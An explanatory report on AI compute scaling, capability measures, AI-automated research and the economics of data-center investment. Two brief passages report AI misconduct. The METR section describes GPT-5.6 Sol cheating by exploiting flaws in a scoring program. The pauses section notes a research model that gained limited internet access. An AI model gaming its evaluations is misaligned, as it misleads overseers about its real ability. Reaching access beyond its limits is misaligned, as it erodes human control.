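That analysis, from May 2026, found that capacity was growing about 3.4-fold a year while the number of tokens users requested was growing about tenfold. The later estimate of 4.6-fold growth for agents is still well below tenfold. The comparison is rough because many tokens come from small models that need little computing, and models keep getting more efficient. A shortage has a mixed effect on AI's share of the economy. It limits how much AI customers can use but raises the price of the most capable models, so sales could keep growing during the shortage.

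### How large a training run could be by 2030

In August 2024, Epoch AI studied whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. At that rate, the largest run would use about 2 × 10²⁹ calculations, 10,000 times as many as OpenAI's GPT-4. The study estimated the largest run that each physical limit would allow:

| Limit | Largest possible run by 2030, as a multiple of GPT-4 |
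|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 500 to 15,000 |
| Power across several sites in the United States | 1,000 to 100,000 |
| Chip manufacturing | 5,000 to 250,000 |
| Training data | 3,000 to 10 million |
| Communication delays | 150,000 to 5 million |

Every range includes or exceeds 10,000, so Epoch AI concluded that runs of this size would probably be possible. It expected power to be the first limit, then chips. *AI in 2030* reached much the same conclusion a year later.

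**Electric power.** The 2024 study used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B as its baseline, which trained on a cluster drawing 27 megawatts. A run in 2030 would use 5,000 times as much computation. But the study projected that chips would become four times as efficient, less precise arithmetic would double efficiency again, and runs would last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 gigawatts. If runs don't get longer, the same method gives about 17 gigawatts. *AI in 2030* extends the trend in power use and gets roughly 10 gigawatts.

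Few sites can supply that much power. The largest power plant in the United States, the Grand Coulee Dam, has a capacity of 6.8 gigawatts, and buyers have already contracted for much of what the country's big plants produce. Connecting a data center directly to a plant can also lead to disputes over who pays for the grid. When Amazon tried to buy 960 megawatts from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, two utilities objected that the deal would let Amazon avoid paying its share of the grid's costs.

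Developers can get around local power shortages by splitting a training run among several data centers, or by generating their own electricity with gas turbines or solar panels and batteries. Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?* argues that power is unlikely to hold back training before 2028 and that the problem looks solvable after that.

The power capacity of AI data centers has so far grown faster than the 2024 study projected. Its forecast was for sites of 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030, but a data center that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had already reached about 1.1 gigawatts by mid-2026. The study also projected that American AI data centers would have about 30 gigawatts of capacity in 2030, up from 3 at the end of 2023. The AI chips sold worldwide by January 2026 would draw more than 10 gigawatts on their own, or about 24 with the study's allowance for cooling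 and other equipment. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72 percent of AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States, which would mean about 17 gigawatts there. Some of those chips were probably not yet running, but the country was still about halfway to the 2030 figure.

Power use will keep rising even as chips improve. Leading chips do about 40 percent more calculations per watt each year, so if the total computing power of new chips grows 2.5-fold a year, the electricity they need grows about 1.8-fold a year.

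**Chips and memory.** Chip production depends on a chain of suppliers that have to expand together. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. TSMC packages each processor with high-bandwidth memory, which comes mostly from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. In 2024, Epoch AI expected packaging and memory to be the main limits on production. By late 2025, memory was perhaps the tightest limit, so chip supply seems to have become a problem before power did.

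Even so, production is growing fast enough for much larger training runs. The 2024 study estimated that a single run in 2030 could use 100 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 20 to 400 million. If the world total of 15 million in January 2026 grows 2.5-fold a year, it will reach almost 590 million by early 2030. A run of 100 million would then use about a sixth of the world's capacity, compared with about 2.5 percent for the largest runs in 2025. Some suppliers are growing much faster than the average. Shipments of Google's AI chips through its manufacturing partner Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents.

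**Training data.** Developers usually enlarge a model and its training data together, so training compute grows roughly with the square of the amount of data. The table's range for data is so wide because the study's highest estimate of the data available in 2030 is 50 times its lowest, which changes the size of the possible training run several thousandfold.

*AI in 2030* estimates that there are between 100 trillion and 1 quadrillion tokens of public text written by humans. The datasets used to train language models had been growing 2.7-fold a year, fast enough to use up that text before 2030, perhaps around 2027. Images, audio and video could add ten times as much data or more, if training on them proves as useful as training on text.

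The other way to get around the limit is to train on synthetic data, which AI models generate. This works best where a program can check the answers, as in coding and mathematics. The Chinese company DeepSeek is thought to have trained its reasoning model R1 on trillions of tokens generated from tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems. Generating and checking so much text takes a lot of computing power, so synthetic data eases the shortage of data but increases demand for chips. Nobody knows how well it will work for skills that are hard to check automatically.

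**Communication delays.** During training, a model processes its data in batches. Each batch must pass through the model's layers in order, forward and then back, before the next can begin. Each step takes a minimum time that adding chips can't remove. Developers can put more data into each batch, but beyond a certain size, larger batches hardly speed up learning. If training compute kept growing fourfold a year, it would not reach even the low end of the study's range for this limit until about 2032.

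### Why larger projects take longer

Even if every physical limit is solvable, the solutions take time. In 2025, Epoch AI argued that this would soon slow the growth of computing power, because larger investments require slower kinds of construction:

| What the developer has to do | Investment | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
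| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data center and a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | About 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time a project takes. Investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold increase all at once. They prefer to expand in steps and see whether one pays off before they fund the next, so longer projects mean a longer wait between steps.

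OpenAI had at least $15 billion worth of computing equipment at the time, and the stock was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, a lab would own $1 trillion worth by about 2030. Epoch AI estimated that longer lead times would delay this to about 2035.

The date of 2035 is less certain than the lead times in the table. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes 1.8 tenfold steps, so one extra year per step would add less than two years. Epoch AI gets a delay of about five years because it assumes that delays accumulate from one round of investment to the next. Companies can avoid some of this by ordering chips, applying for permits and starting construction before they know whether earlier projects have succeeded. They can also build faster than usual, as Elon Musk's xAI did when it finished its first Colossus data center in 122 days instead of the typical one to two years. Epoch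 AI acknowledges these points and says the effect could be smaller than its estimate, but it still expects a slowdown.

The leading labs' spending showed no such slowdown by late 2026. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's spending on computing was growing about threefold a year, faster than the 2.2-fold growth in the lead-time calculation. Anthropic's spending was growing fourfold a year and reached almost $10 billion in the third quarter. This is not yet strong evidence against the argument, because much of that money went to data centers that companies had planned one or two years earlier. The longest delays would begin when the industry needs many new chip factories.

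### Has training compute slowed?

Sevilla and Edelman predicted in 2025 that training compute, which had been multiplying by 5 each year, would slow to multiplying by 2.5 to 3 each year within about two years. They argued that once training runs stop getting longer, training compute can grow only through increases in the computing power of the clusters. Developers could keep up the old pace for a couple of years by devoting a larger share of their chips to a single run, but Sevilla and Edelman thought this unlikely.

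The public record seems to support them. In mid-2026 the largest known training run was still xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations. That is 25 times as many as GPT-4 used 28 months earlier, so the largest known run grew about fourfold a year. If it had then grown fivefold over the next year, it would have reached about 2.5 × 10²⁷ by mid-2026. But developers now reveal so little about their training runs that a larger one could easily have gone unreported.

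Evidence about the equipment is mixed. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3-fold a year, only slightly above the predicted range. But OpenAI's total computing power grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025. The labs therefore have enough chips to keep training compute growing at least fourfold a year if they spread training runs across several sites. Nobody outside the companies knows whether they are doing so.

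Fourfold annual growth can't continue for long unless chip production speeds up. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI computing power in 2025. If their computing power grows fourfold a year while the world's total grows 2.6-fold, they would use all of it in about three years. Well before then, they would have to outbid Google, Meta and everyone else for chips, or their growth would fall to that of the industry as a whole.

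A slowdown to that rate would not rule out a steep rise in AI's share of the economy. Spending on AI chips grew 63 percent in 2025, and the five largest cloud companies plan to double their total capital expenditure in 2026. If the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew 63 to 100 percent a year, it would reach 1 percent of today's world GDP in three to four and a half years. To keep tripling instead, revenue would have to grow much faster than spending on chips.

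## Gains in AI capability, and what could speed them up or slow them down

AI models have improved at a fairly steady pace since 2024, but developers have had to multiply their computing power every year to sustain it. Rough calculations suggest that if training compute grew 2.5-fold a year instead of fivefold, capability would improve a quarter to a third more slowly. AI that does AI research could make up the difference or even speed progress up. In late 2026 this feedback loop seemed to be near the strength at which it would sustain itself, but the estimates are too rough to show whether it was above or below that level.

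### Scaling laws

During its main training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next token in a text. Researchers measure its errors by the loss, which is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of e^(−2), or about 14 percent. A lower loss means better predictions.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the loss falls along smooth curves as developers add computing power, data or parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They tested models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, then trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula with both size and data in it:

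L(N, D) = E + a ÷ N^p + b ÷ D^q

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is that from its limited training. The constants a, b, p and q come from the experiments.

Training compute is roughly six times the number of model parameters times the number of training tokens, so a developer with a fixed compute budget has to choose between a larger model and more data. For ten times the compute, Kaplan's team recommended a model 5.5 times as large and 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann's team found that both should grow about 3.2-fold. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model a quarter the size of the earlier Gopher, trained with the same compute on more than four times as much text. Chinchilla did better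 on a wide range of tests and needed less compute to run. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) tried to replicate the fit and questioned the constants and confidence intervals that Hoffmann's team had reported.

If a developer balances size and data well, the part of the loss above E falls with total compute roughly as

reducible loss ∝ compute^(−α)

With an exponent α of 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.05) = 0.89, a cut of 11 percent.

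| Compute multiplied by | 10 | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reducible loss that remains | 89% | 79% | 63% | 50% |

The value 0.05 comes from Kaplan and colleagues, who fitted it to the whole loss without allowing for an irreducible part, E. If E made up half of the loss, an 11 percent fall in the total would be a 22 percent fall in the reducible part, which implies a higher exponent. With a higher exponent, a given reduction takes less compute, but each further reduction of the same proportion still takes the same multiple of compute.

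This is why steady gains need exponentially growing inputs. A developer who goes from 1 unit of compute to 10 cuts the reducible loss by 11 percent, and the next 11 percent takes 90 more units. Adding one unit to the first 10 would cut it by only 0.5 percent. The pattern is also not guaranteed to hold. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats it as a local empirical model because experiments in different ranges can give different slopes.

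### Why a lower loss doesn't directly predict usefulness

The loss averages over every token, including many that are easy or unimportant. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will finish 37 percent of such tasks. At 99.9 percent, it will finish 90 percent. A small improvement in average accuracy can therefore turn a tool that usually fails into one that usually works. But users may not notice a small improvement if, for example, the model has only become better at recalling obscure names.

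The formula also covers only the first stage of training. Developers now follow it with reinforcement learning, in which they reward a model for successful answers. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, get much of their ability from this stage. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that scaling laws for reinforcement learning remain largely unpublished. Researchers therefore have to test models to see how capable they are.

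### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark (a standard set of test questions) stops being useful once models answer nearly everything correctly. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks, nearly 40 when Epoch AI introduced it. A statistical model estimates each benchmark's difficulty using results from AI models that took several of them, then gives every AI model a single score. The scale is arbitrary. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, as the website Globaia explains, so only the differences between scores are meaningful.

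According to Epoch AI, the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. In an earlier analysis of data going back to late 2021, Epoch AI found that the pace had increased from about 8 points a year to 15 in April 2024.

In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174, according to *The Epoch Brief* of November 11. The 14-point trend had projected 168 for that week, with a 90 percent range of 164 to 174. The model was about five months ahead of the trend but still within the projected range, at its upper limit, so this one result is weak evidence that progress has sped up again.

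Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the index rises by about 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute, so ten times the compute would add 15 points. At that rate, a rise of 14 points a year implies that effective compute, which also counts better algorithms, grows 8.6-fold a year (e^(14 ÷ 6.5)). That is close to the tenfold growth that Genewein and colleagues estimate.

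The same slope gives a rough estimate of how much a slowdown in computing growth would matter. If training compute grew 2.5-fold a year instead of fivefold while algorithms kept improving at the same rate, the index would gain 4.5 fewer points a year (6.5 × ln(2)), a reduction of about a third from the current pace. But the slope fits the earlier period badly. The index was then rising 6 points a year, which would imply that effective compute was growing only 2.5-fold a year, but training compute alone was growing faster than that. Reasoning models seem to have changed how much capability a given amount of compute yields, and another new technique could change it again.

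### METR's task lengths

Growth in METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time, has also sped up. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives METR's doubling time as 196 days over 2019–2025 but 131 days since 2023. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports a later estimate of 129 days, or about sevenfold growth a year.

The horizon grew exponentially while the ECI rose in a straight line, although both measure roughly the same models. Whether capability is growing exponentially therefore depends on the units, and neither measure converts directly into economic value.

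*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that better algorithms account for 46 percent of the growth in time horizons and more compute for the rest. If so, slowing the growth of training compute from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year would slow the horizon's growth by about 23 percent, to a doubling every 168 days. The ECI calculation gives a larger slowdown.

The measure refers to how long tasks take humans, though people often misread it as how long an AI can work alone. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, so a 16-hour task may take an agent far less time. A 50 percent success rate is too low for much paid work. In a simple model proposed by the philosopher Toby Ord, an AI has the same chance of failing in each hour's worth of human work. An AI with a 16-hour horizon would then succeed 80 percent of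 the time on tasks of about 5 hours, and 99 percent of the time only on tasks of about 14 minutes.

More serious criticisms concern the data on long tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's test suite take humans 16 hours or longer, according to the news site The Decoder, and Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours. METR (2026) had measured human completion times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. METR also acknowledges that its choice of tasks somewhat affects the trend.

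Scores are even harder to interpret when a model cheats by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the task. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports a score of 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. At one doubling every 129 days, that gap equals more than a year and a half of progress. Metavert adds that reviewers rejected at least 16 percent of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours, and that METR's public data lack time horizons for most recent leading models.

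The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis have called it misguided to predict future AI capabilities from METR's graph. Nathan Witkin, a research writer at New York University, thinks the graph should not change anyone's views at all. These critics have a strong case against relying on the exact length of the longest tasks, but they go too far in dismissing the overall trend. The ECI began rising faster at about the same time, and Genewein and colleagues cite very long real projects, such as translating a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks.

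### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests economically valuable work more directly. It gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent scored 2.5 percent. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, against about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

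GPT-6 Astra had scored 169 on the ECI, so a 5-point increase came with nearly twice as many completed projects. This is to be expected if many projects need a long series of correct steps. Smooth progress on benchmarks can therefore bring sudden gains in useful work.

The score can't do much more than double, because it is capped at 100 percent. It is also a share of freelance projects rather than of the economy. These projects come with written instructions and end in a file that someone can inspect, while many jobs also involve deciding what needs doing and dealing with colleagues.

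### The falling cost of a given capability

The cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score has been falling even faster than most estimates of algorithmic progress suggest. Genewein and colleagues cite an average fall of 13-fold a year across tests of reasoning, mathematics and science. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) gives an example well above that average. The cost of scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents.

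Part of the fall reflects competition and better ways of serving many users at once, which may not keep producing gains at this rate. Genewein's team therefore also makes a more cautious projection based only on hardware and algorithms, in which the computing cost of a fixed task falls fourfold a year. Work that costs $1 billion in computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. If this projection is right, anything AI can do at great expense today will become cheap, even if the best models never improve.

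Lower costs raise AI's share of the economy only if use grows faster than prices fall. So far it has, partly because developers have offered better models, for which customers pay more.

### AI that does AI research

So far, companies have improved AI by buying more chips and hiring more people. If AI models do the research that produces better models, each gain in capability will help produce the next.

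Economists describe research with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, applies it to AI. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work it does per unit of computing, and let R be research effort. Then

yearly increase in A = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

Here δ is a constant for the productivity of research. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for duplicated work, since twice as many researchers usually make less than twice as many discoveries. The exponent β is greater than 0 and measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

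growth rate of A = δ × R^λ × A^(−β)

If a fixed number of humans do all the research, R stays the same while A rises, so growth slows down. Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, K. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R = K × A. Substituting this gives

growth rate of A = δ × K^λ × A^(λ−β)

The growth rate now rises with A if λ is greater than β, that is, if the extra researchers outweigh the growing difficulty of the research. With λ = 0.75 and β = 0.5, every doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by 19 percent, and progress keeps accelerating without any new chips. If the two values are swapped, every doubling lowers the growth rate by 16 percent, and progress slows. Ord notes that this version only makes AI researchers more numerous. They could also become more intelligent, so it may understate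 how fast progress could be.

### How strong the feedback was in 2026

In practice, humans still direct AI research, so the full-automation version doesn't yet apply. Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition for partial automation by following one trip around the loop. Progress sustains itself if

(return to research) × (extra research effort per ECI point) × (ECI points per unit of efficiency) > 1

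Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been growing about threefold a year, which puts the first factor at 1. The third factor is the 6.5 points mentioned above. The condition then holds if each ECI point raises research effort by more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 percent.

To estimate the actual figure, they use a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. That gain came over about 16 ECI points, starting from early 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded, which is below the threshold. They think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, so the true gain per point may be even lower.

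Feedback below the threshold still speeds up progress. With these numbers, the product of the three factors is 0.56. If an outside push raised efficiency by 1 percent, the total gain would eventually reach 1 ÷ (1 − 0.56), or about 2.3 percent, and then stop growing.

But the 9 percent is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful for research. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, it would be 19 percent per point, which is above the threshold. The threshold also depends on how fast algorithms have been improving, for which the paper lists very different estimates:

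| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Extra research effort per ECI point needed for self-sustaining acceleration |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | 18% |
| 3-fold | 15% |
| 10-fold | 7% |

With the highest estimate, even 9 percent would be enough.

A second 2026 paper finds the same weak point by a different route. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Karthik Tadepalli of the research group GovAI, separates two kinds of progress. AI has to become able to do a larger share of research tasks, or the tasks left to humans will hold everything up. It also has to do those tasks with less computing, or a fixed stock of chips will be spread too thin. Acceleration requires a return above 1 on both:

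| Kind of progress | Estimated return | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Share of research tasks AI can do | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |
| Efficiency on those tasks | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Both conditions held in 49 percent of simulations that varied the inputs over their plausible ranges. Tadepalli warns that this figure is not the probability of an acceleration. The model also leaves out the computing needed for experiments. Progress accelerated in 85 percent of the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency gains, and in none of the fifth with the slowest. Better data on efficiency would therefore do more to settle the dispute than longer task horizons would.

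AI's role in research was growing quickly. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Humans still supervised the work. Anthropic's staff divided it into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had automated each one. For the estimate, they used ratings from Anthropic's own models.

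Even if the 26 percent of work that AI leads took no human time, the same people could do only 1.35 times as much (1 ÷ 0.74), assuming the other 74 percent took as long as before. A fourfold gain from automation alone would require a share of 75 percent. AI also helps with work that it doesn't lead, so the real gain could be larger than 1.35. The rise in the share over six months is more informative than its level, because each added percentage point raises output by more than the one before. Going from 80 to 90 percent, for example, would double output.

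Cunningham and colleagues collect other signs of growing use. Anthropic compared Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers and found that Mythos Preview did better 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for models from 2025. OpenAI said that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding work had grown 100-fold in six months. This shows how much its researchers value AI, but computing is an input to research and doesn't measure discoveries.

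### What could weaken the feedback

Ideas get harder to find partly because each one can be discovered only once. AI developers, for example, have already made large gains by removing duplicated text from their datasets and by correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data, as Chinchilla did, and they can't make those gains again. In industries from farming to semiconductors, keeping progress steady has taken more and more research effort.

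A shortage of computing for experiments could be a tighter limit. Most research ideas fail, and researchers have to train models to find out which ones work. In 2024, about 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing went to experiments and other work outside its final training runs, according to an estimate that Cunningham's team cites. If AI produced ten times as many ideas but researchers had no more chips to test them on, most of the ideas would have to wait to be tested. No one knows how far better judgment about which experiments to run could replace running them. One attempt to measure this from past spending was inconclusive.

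Progress in algorithms could also slow if computing power stopped growing, because many of the best algorithms help most at large scale. But researchers may have found such algorithms because they expected computing power to grow. If chips became scarce, researchers might look for methods that work at a smaller scale.

AI may also speed up some parts of research much more than others. Suppose a training process has two stages that each use half of the computing. Even if AI eliminated the computing needed for one stage, the whole process would become only twice as efficient. Progress would speed up only until the other stage accounted for most of the computing.

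Ord emphasizes generation time, which is how long it takes to get from one model to a better successor. If each generation triples efficiency and takes six months, efficiency grows ninefold a year, which is fast but still exponential. For progress to approach infinity by a fixed date, as it does in some mathematical models, generations must keep getting shorter. If they took six months, then three, then one and a half, and so on, an unlimited number would fit into a single year. But training runs and tests take a minimum amount of time, so Ord expects any period of shortening generations to end when they can't get any shorter.

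Even if AI research accelerated, the economy might not keep pace. AI learns fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in programming, mathematics and much of AI research. Cunningham and colleagues think that, in the near term, progress is more likely to accelerate in these narrow abilities than across most kinds of work. Faster narrow progress could still raise AI's share of the economy, since programming is already a large market. But the stronger forms of the steep-rise claim depend on AI continuing to improve at work whose results are hard to check.

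### Pauses and legal limits

Companies and governments could also slow progress on purpose, as OpenAI did twice in 2026. On August 18 it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026). It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Even if both pauses had halted all progress at OpenAI, the 25 days lost would amount to only about one ECI point at the recent pace. OpenAI says its stricter safety requirements are also slowing releases. These requirements may matter more than the pauses because they apply to every model.

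At the end of November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) reports that they suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. The proposal would therefore in effect limit how low the loss may go. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, the first author of *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expects such a limit to push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which can make a model more useful without improving its predictions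 of ordinary text.

A legal limit would bind companies that refused to join an agreement. The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in the US Congress, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) notes that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Even if the bill passed at once, the best models could gain 21 ECI points in that time at the recent pace. Local opposition may have a quicker effect. Cunningham and colleagues cite at least 20 American data center projects that developers canceled in the first three months of 2026 after residents protested.

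A strict limit on capability would mainly threaten the steep-rise claim, because people could keep adopting existing models. But it could also threaten the floor claim for sales. Developers have offset falling prices by selling better models. If they could no longer do that, and competition kept cutting the price of existing capabilities severalfold a year, AI revenue could shrink even as people used more AI.

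## Whether the investment can be paid for, and how earlier booms ended

Better AI models need more computing power every year, and AI companies don't yet earn enough to pay for all of it, so they rely on investors, who expect to get their money back from future customers. By a rough calculation, the data centers planned through 2027 will pay off only if AI earns about $1 trillion a year by 2028. In earlier booms, investment fell for years after the peak, even though use of the technology kept growing.

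### How investment and revenue feed each other

Investors buy a cloud company's shares or bonds, and the company builds a data center. An AI developer rents the center's chips, trains a better model and sells access to it. Customers' payments cover the rent, and if those payments grow quickly, investors are willing to fund a larger data center. If customers instead spend less than expected, developers rent less computing, lenders ask for higher interest and companies build less.

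Investment can fall even if revenue keeps growing, only more slowly. Suppose an industry needs $3 of equipment for every dollar of yearly revenue. If revenue doubles from $100 billion to $200 billion, companies have to buy $300 billion of equipment. If revenue then grows by 50 percent, to $300 billion, they need another $300 billion. If it grows by 25 percent after that, to $375 billion, they need only $225 billion, so investment drops by a quarter. Economists call this the accelerator effect. Replacing worn-out equipment, which the example ignores, would soften the drop.

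Borrowing makes a slowdown more dangerous, because a company has to repay its lenders even if its data centers are half empty. The largest cloud companies used to pay for most construction out of their profits. They now borrow to pay for a rising share of it, according to the Bank for International Settlements' *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026). The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) cited industry estimates that AI infrastructure could cost more than $5 trillion over five years. The Bank of England expected about half of that to come from outside investors, mostly as debt.

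### A break-even calculation

How much does a data center have to earn? Suppose a company spends $100 on one. Chips and other gear make up about 80 percent of the cost, according to Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, which leaves $20 for the building and its power supply. The other assumptions here are round numbers chosen for illustration:

- The equipment lasts 5 years and the building lasts 20.
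- Electricity, staff and repairs cost $5 a year.
- Investors require a return of 10 percent a year.

To recover a cost C over n years with a yearly return r, the owner has to earn this much every year:

C × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^(−n))

That comes to $21.10 for the equipment and $2.35 for the building. With running costs, the data center has to bring in about $28.50 a year for every $100 invested.

The five largest cloud companies plan about $755 billion of capital expenditure in 2026. If everything above their 2022 level is AI spending, that comes to $600 billion, which would have to earn the data centers' owners $171 billion a year. Customers of AI developers would have to pay more than that, because the developers also have staff and other costs to cover. By Tully's account, Anthropic spent $5.6 billion of its $11.6 billion in revenue on computing in the second quarter of 2026, a little under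 half. If developers in general spend half their revenue on computing, their customers have to pay twice what the data centers' owners need.

| Assumption changed | Needed per year for each $100 invested | Needed per year for $600 billion | Needed from developers' customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $28.50 | $171 billion | $341 billion |
| Equipment lasts 3 years | $39.50 | $237 billion | $474 billion |
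| Equipment lasts 7 years | $23.80 | $143 billion | $285 billion |
| Required return of 5% | $25.10 | $150 billion | $301 billion |
| Required return of 15% | $32.10 | $192 billion | $385 billion |
| Running costs of $10 a year | $33.50 | $201 billion | $401 billion |
| Data center idle for its first year | $35.40 | $212 billion | $425 billion |

Whether the investment can be paid for depends more on how long the chips stay useful than on the return investors ask for. Delays in buildings or power connections are also expensive, because the chips become outdated while they sit unused.

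These figures cover only spending in 2026, but the companies also have to recover what they spend on data centers in other years. Their spending above the 2022 level totals about $1.8 trillion for the five companies from 2024 to 2027, if the 2027 estimate is right. Under the basic assumptions, customers would have to pay about $1 trillion in 2028 to cover it. OpenAI and Anthropic's latest combined run rate was $131 billion. By late 2028 it would reach $524 billion if it doubled every year and about $1.2 trillion if it tripled every year.

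Other companies' AI revenue also counts toward the $1 trillion. Google and Meta use many of their chips to improve search and advertising, so some of the return will come through ad sales. Still, the plans for 2027 make sense only if AI revenue multiplies within about two years.

If that revenue doesn't arrive, the owners lose money, but they have little reason to shut down a data center that still earns more than it costs to run. In this example, the running costs are $5 a year, less than a fifth of the break-even revenue. The owners could therefore cut prices a long way and keep every chip in use, while investors refused to pay for any more.

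### Where the $6 trillion figure comes from

The consulting firm Bain & Company estimates that AI will need about $6 trillion of annual revenue by 2031 (Dina, 2026, *AI needs $6tn a year by 2031*). Bain expects annual spending on AI infrastructure to reach as much as $1.5 trillion and assumes that capital expenditure will equal about 25 percent of the industry's revenue, in line with trends among cloud providers. Dividing $1.5 trillion by 0.25 gives $6 trillion.

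The result depends heavily on the ratio. At 40 percent, the industry would need only $3.75 trillion. Five years of spending at $1.5 trillion a year would require about $4.3 trillion from customers on the break-even assumptions above. Spending would take time to reach that level, so the requirement in 2031 would be lower.

Bain & Company used the same ratio a year earlier. Its *$2 trillion in new revenue needed to fund AI’s scaling trend* (2025) put the revenue required by 2030 at $2 trillion and found the industry on course to fall $800 billion short. DataCenterNews Asia Pacific reported that the $2 trillion figure was based on $500 billion of yearly investment. The required revenue tripled over the next year because the expected investment tripled.

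Bain thinks existing kinds of AI product could bring in $1.2 trillion to $1.8 trillion by 2031, mostly from businesses. That leaves a gap of at least $4.2 trillion. Dina lists the sources Bain suggests for filling it, including chatbots that carry advertising (potentially $200 billion or more), self-driving vehicles and industrial automation ($400 billion), and robots and simulations ($900 billion). These add up to about $1.5 trillion, so products that nobody sells yet would have to fill most of the gap. Quinn (2026) therefore argues in *New Innovation Is Required to Fund AI’s $6 Trillion Buildout* that AI must do more than boost productivity to justify the investment.

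The $6 trillion is the revenue that a certain level of investment would require, and Bain doesn't predict that the industry will earn it. At the same ratio, revenue of only $1.8 trillion in 2031 would support about $450 billion of investment a year. Bain expects the five largest cloud companies alone to spend $780 billion in 2026. AI revenue could therefore grow enormously over five years while investment fell below its current level.

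### Anthropic's commitments

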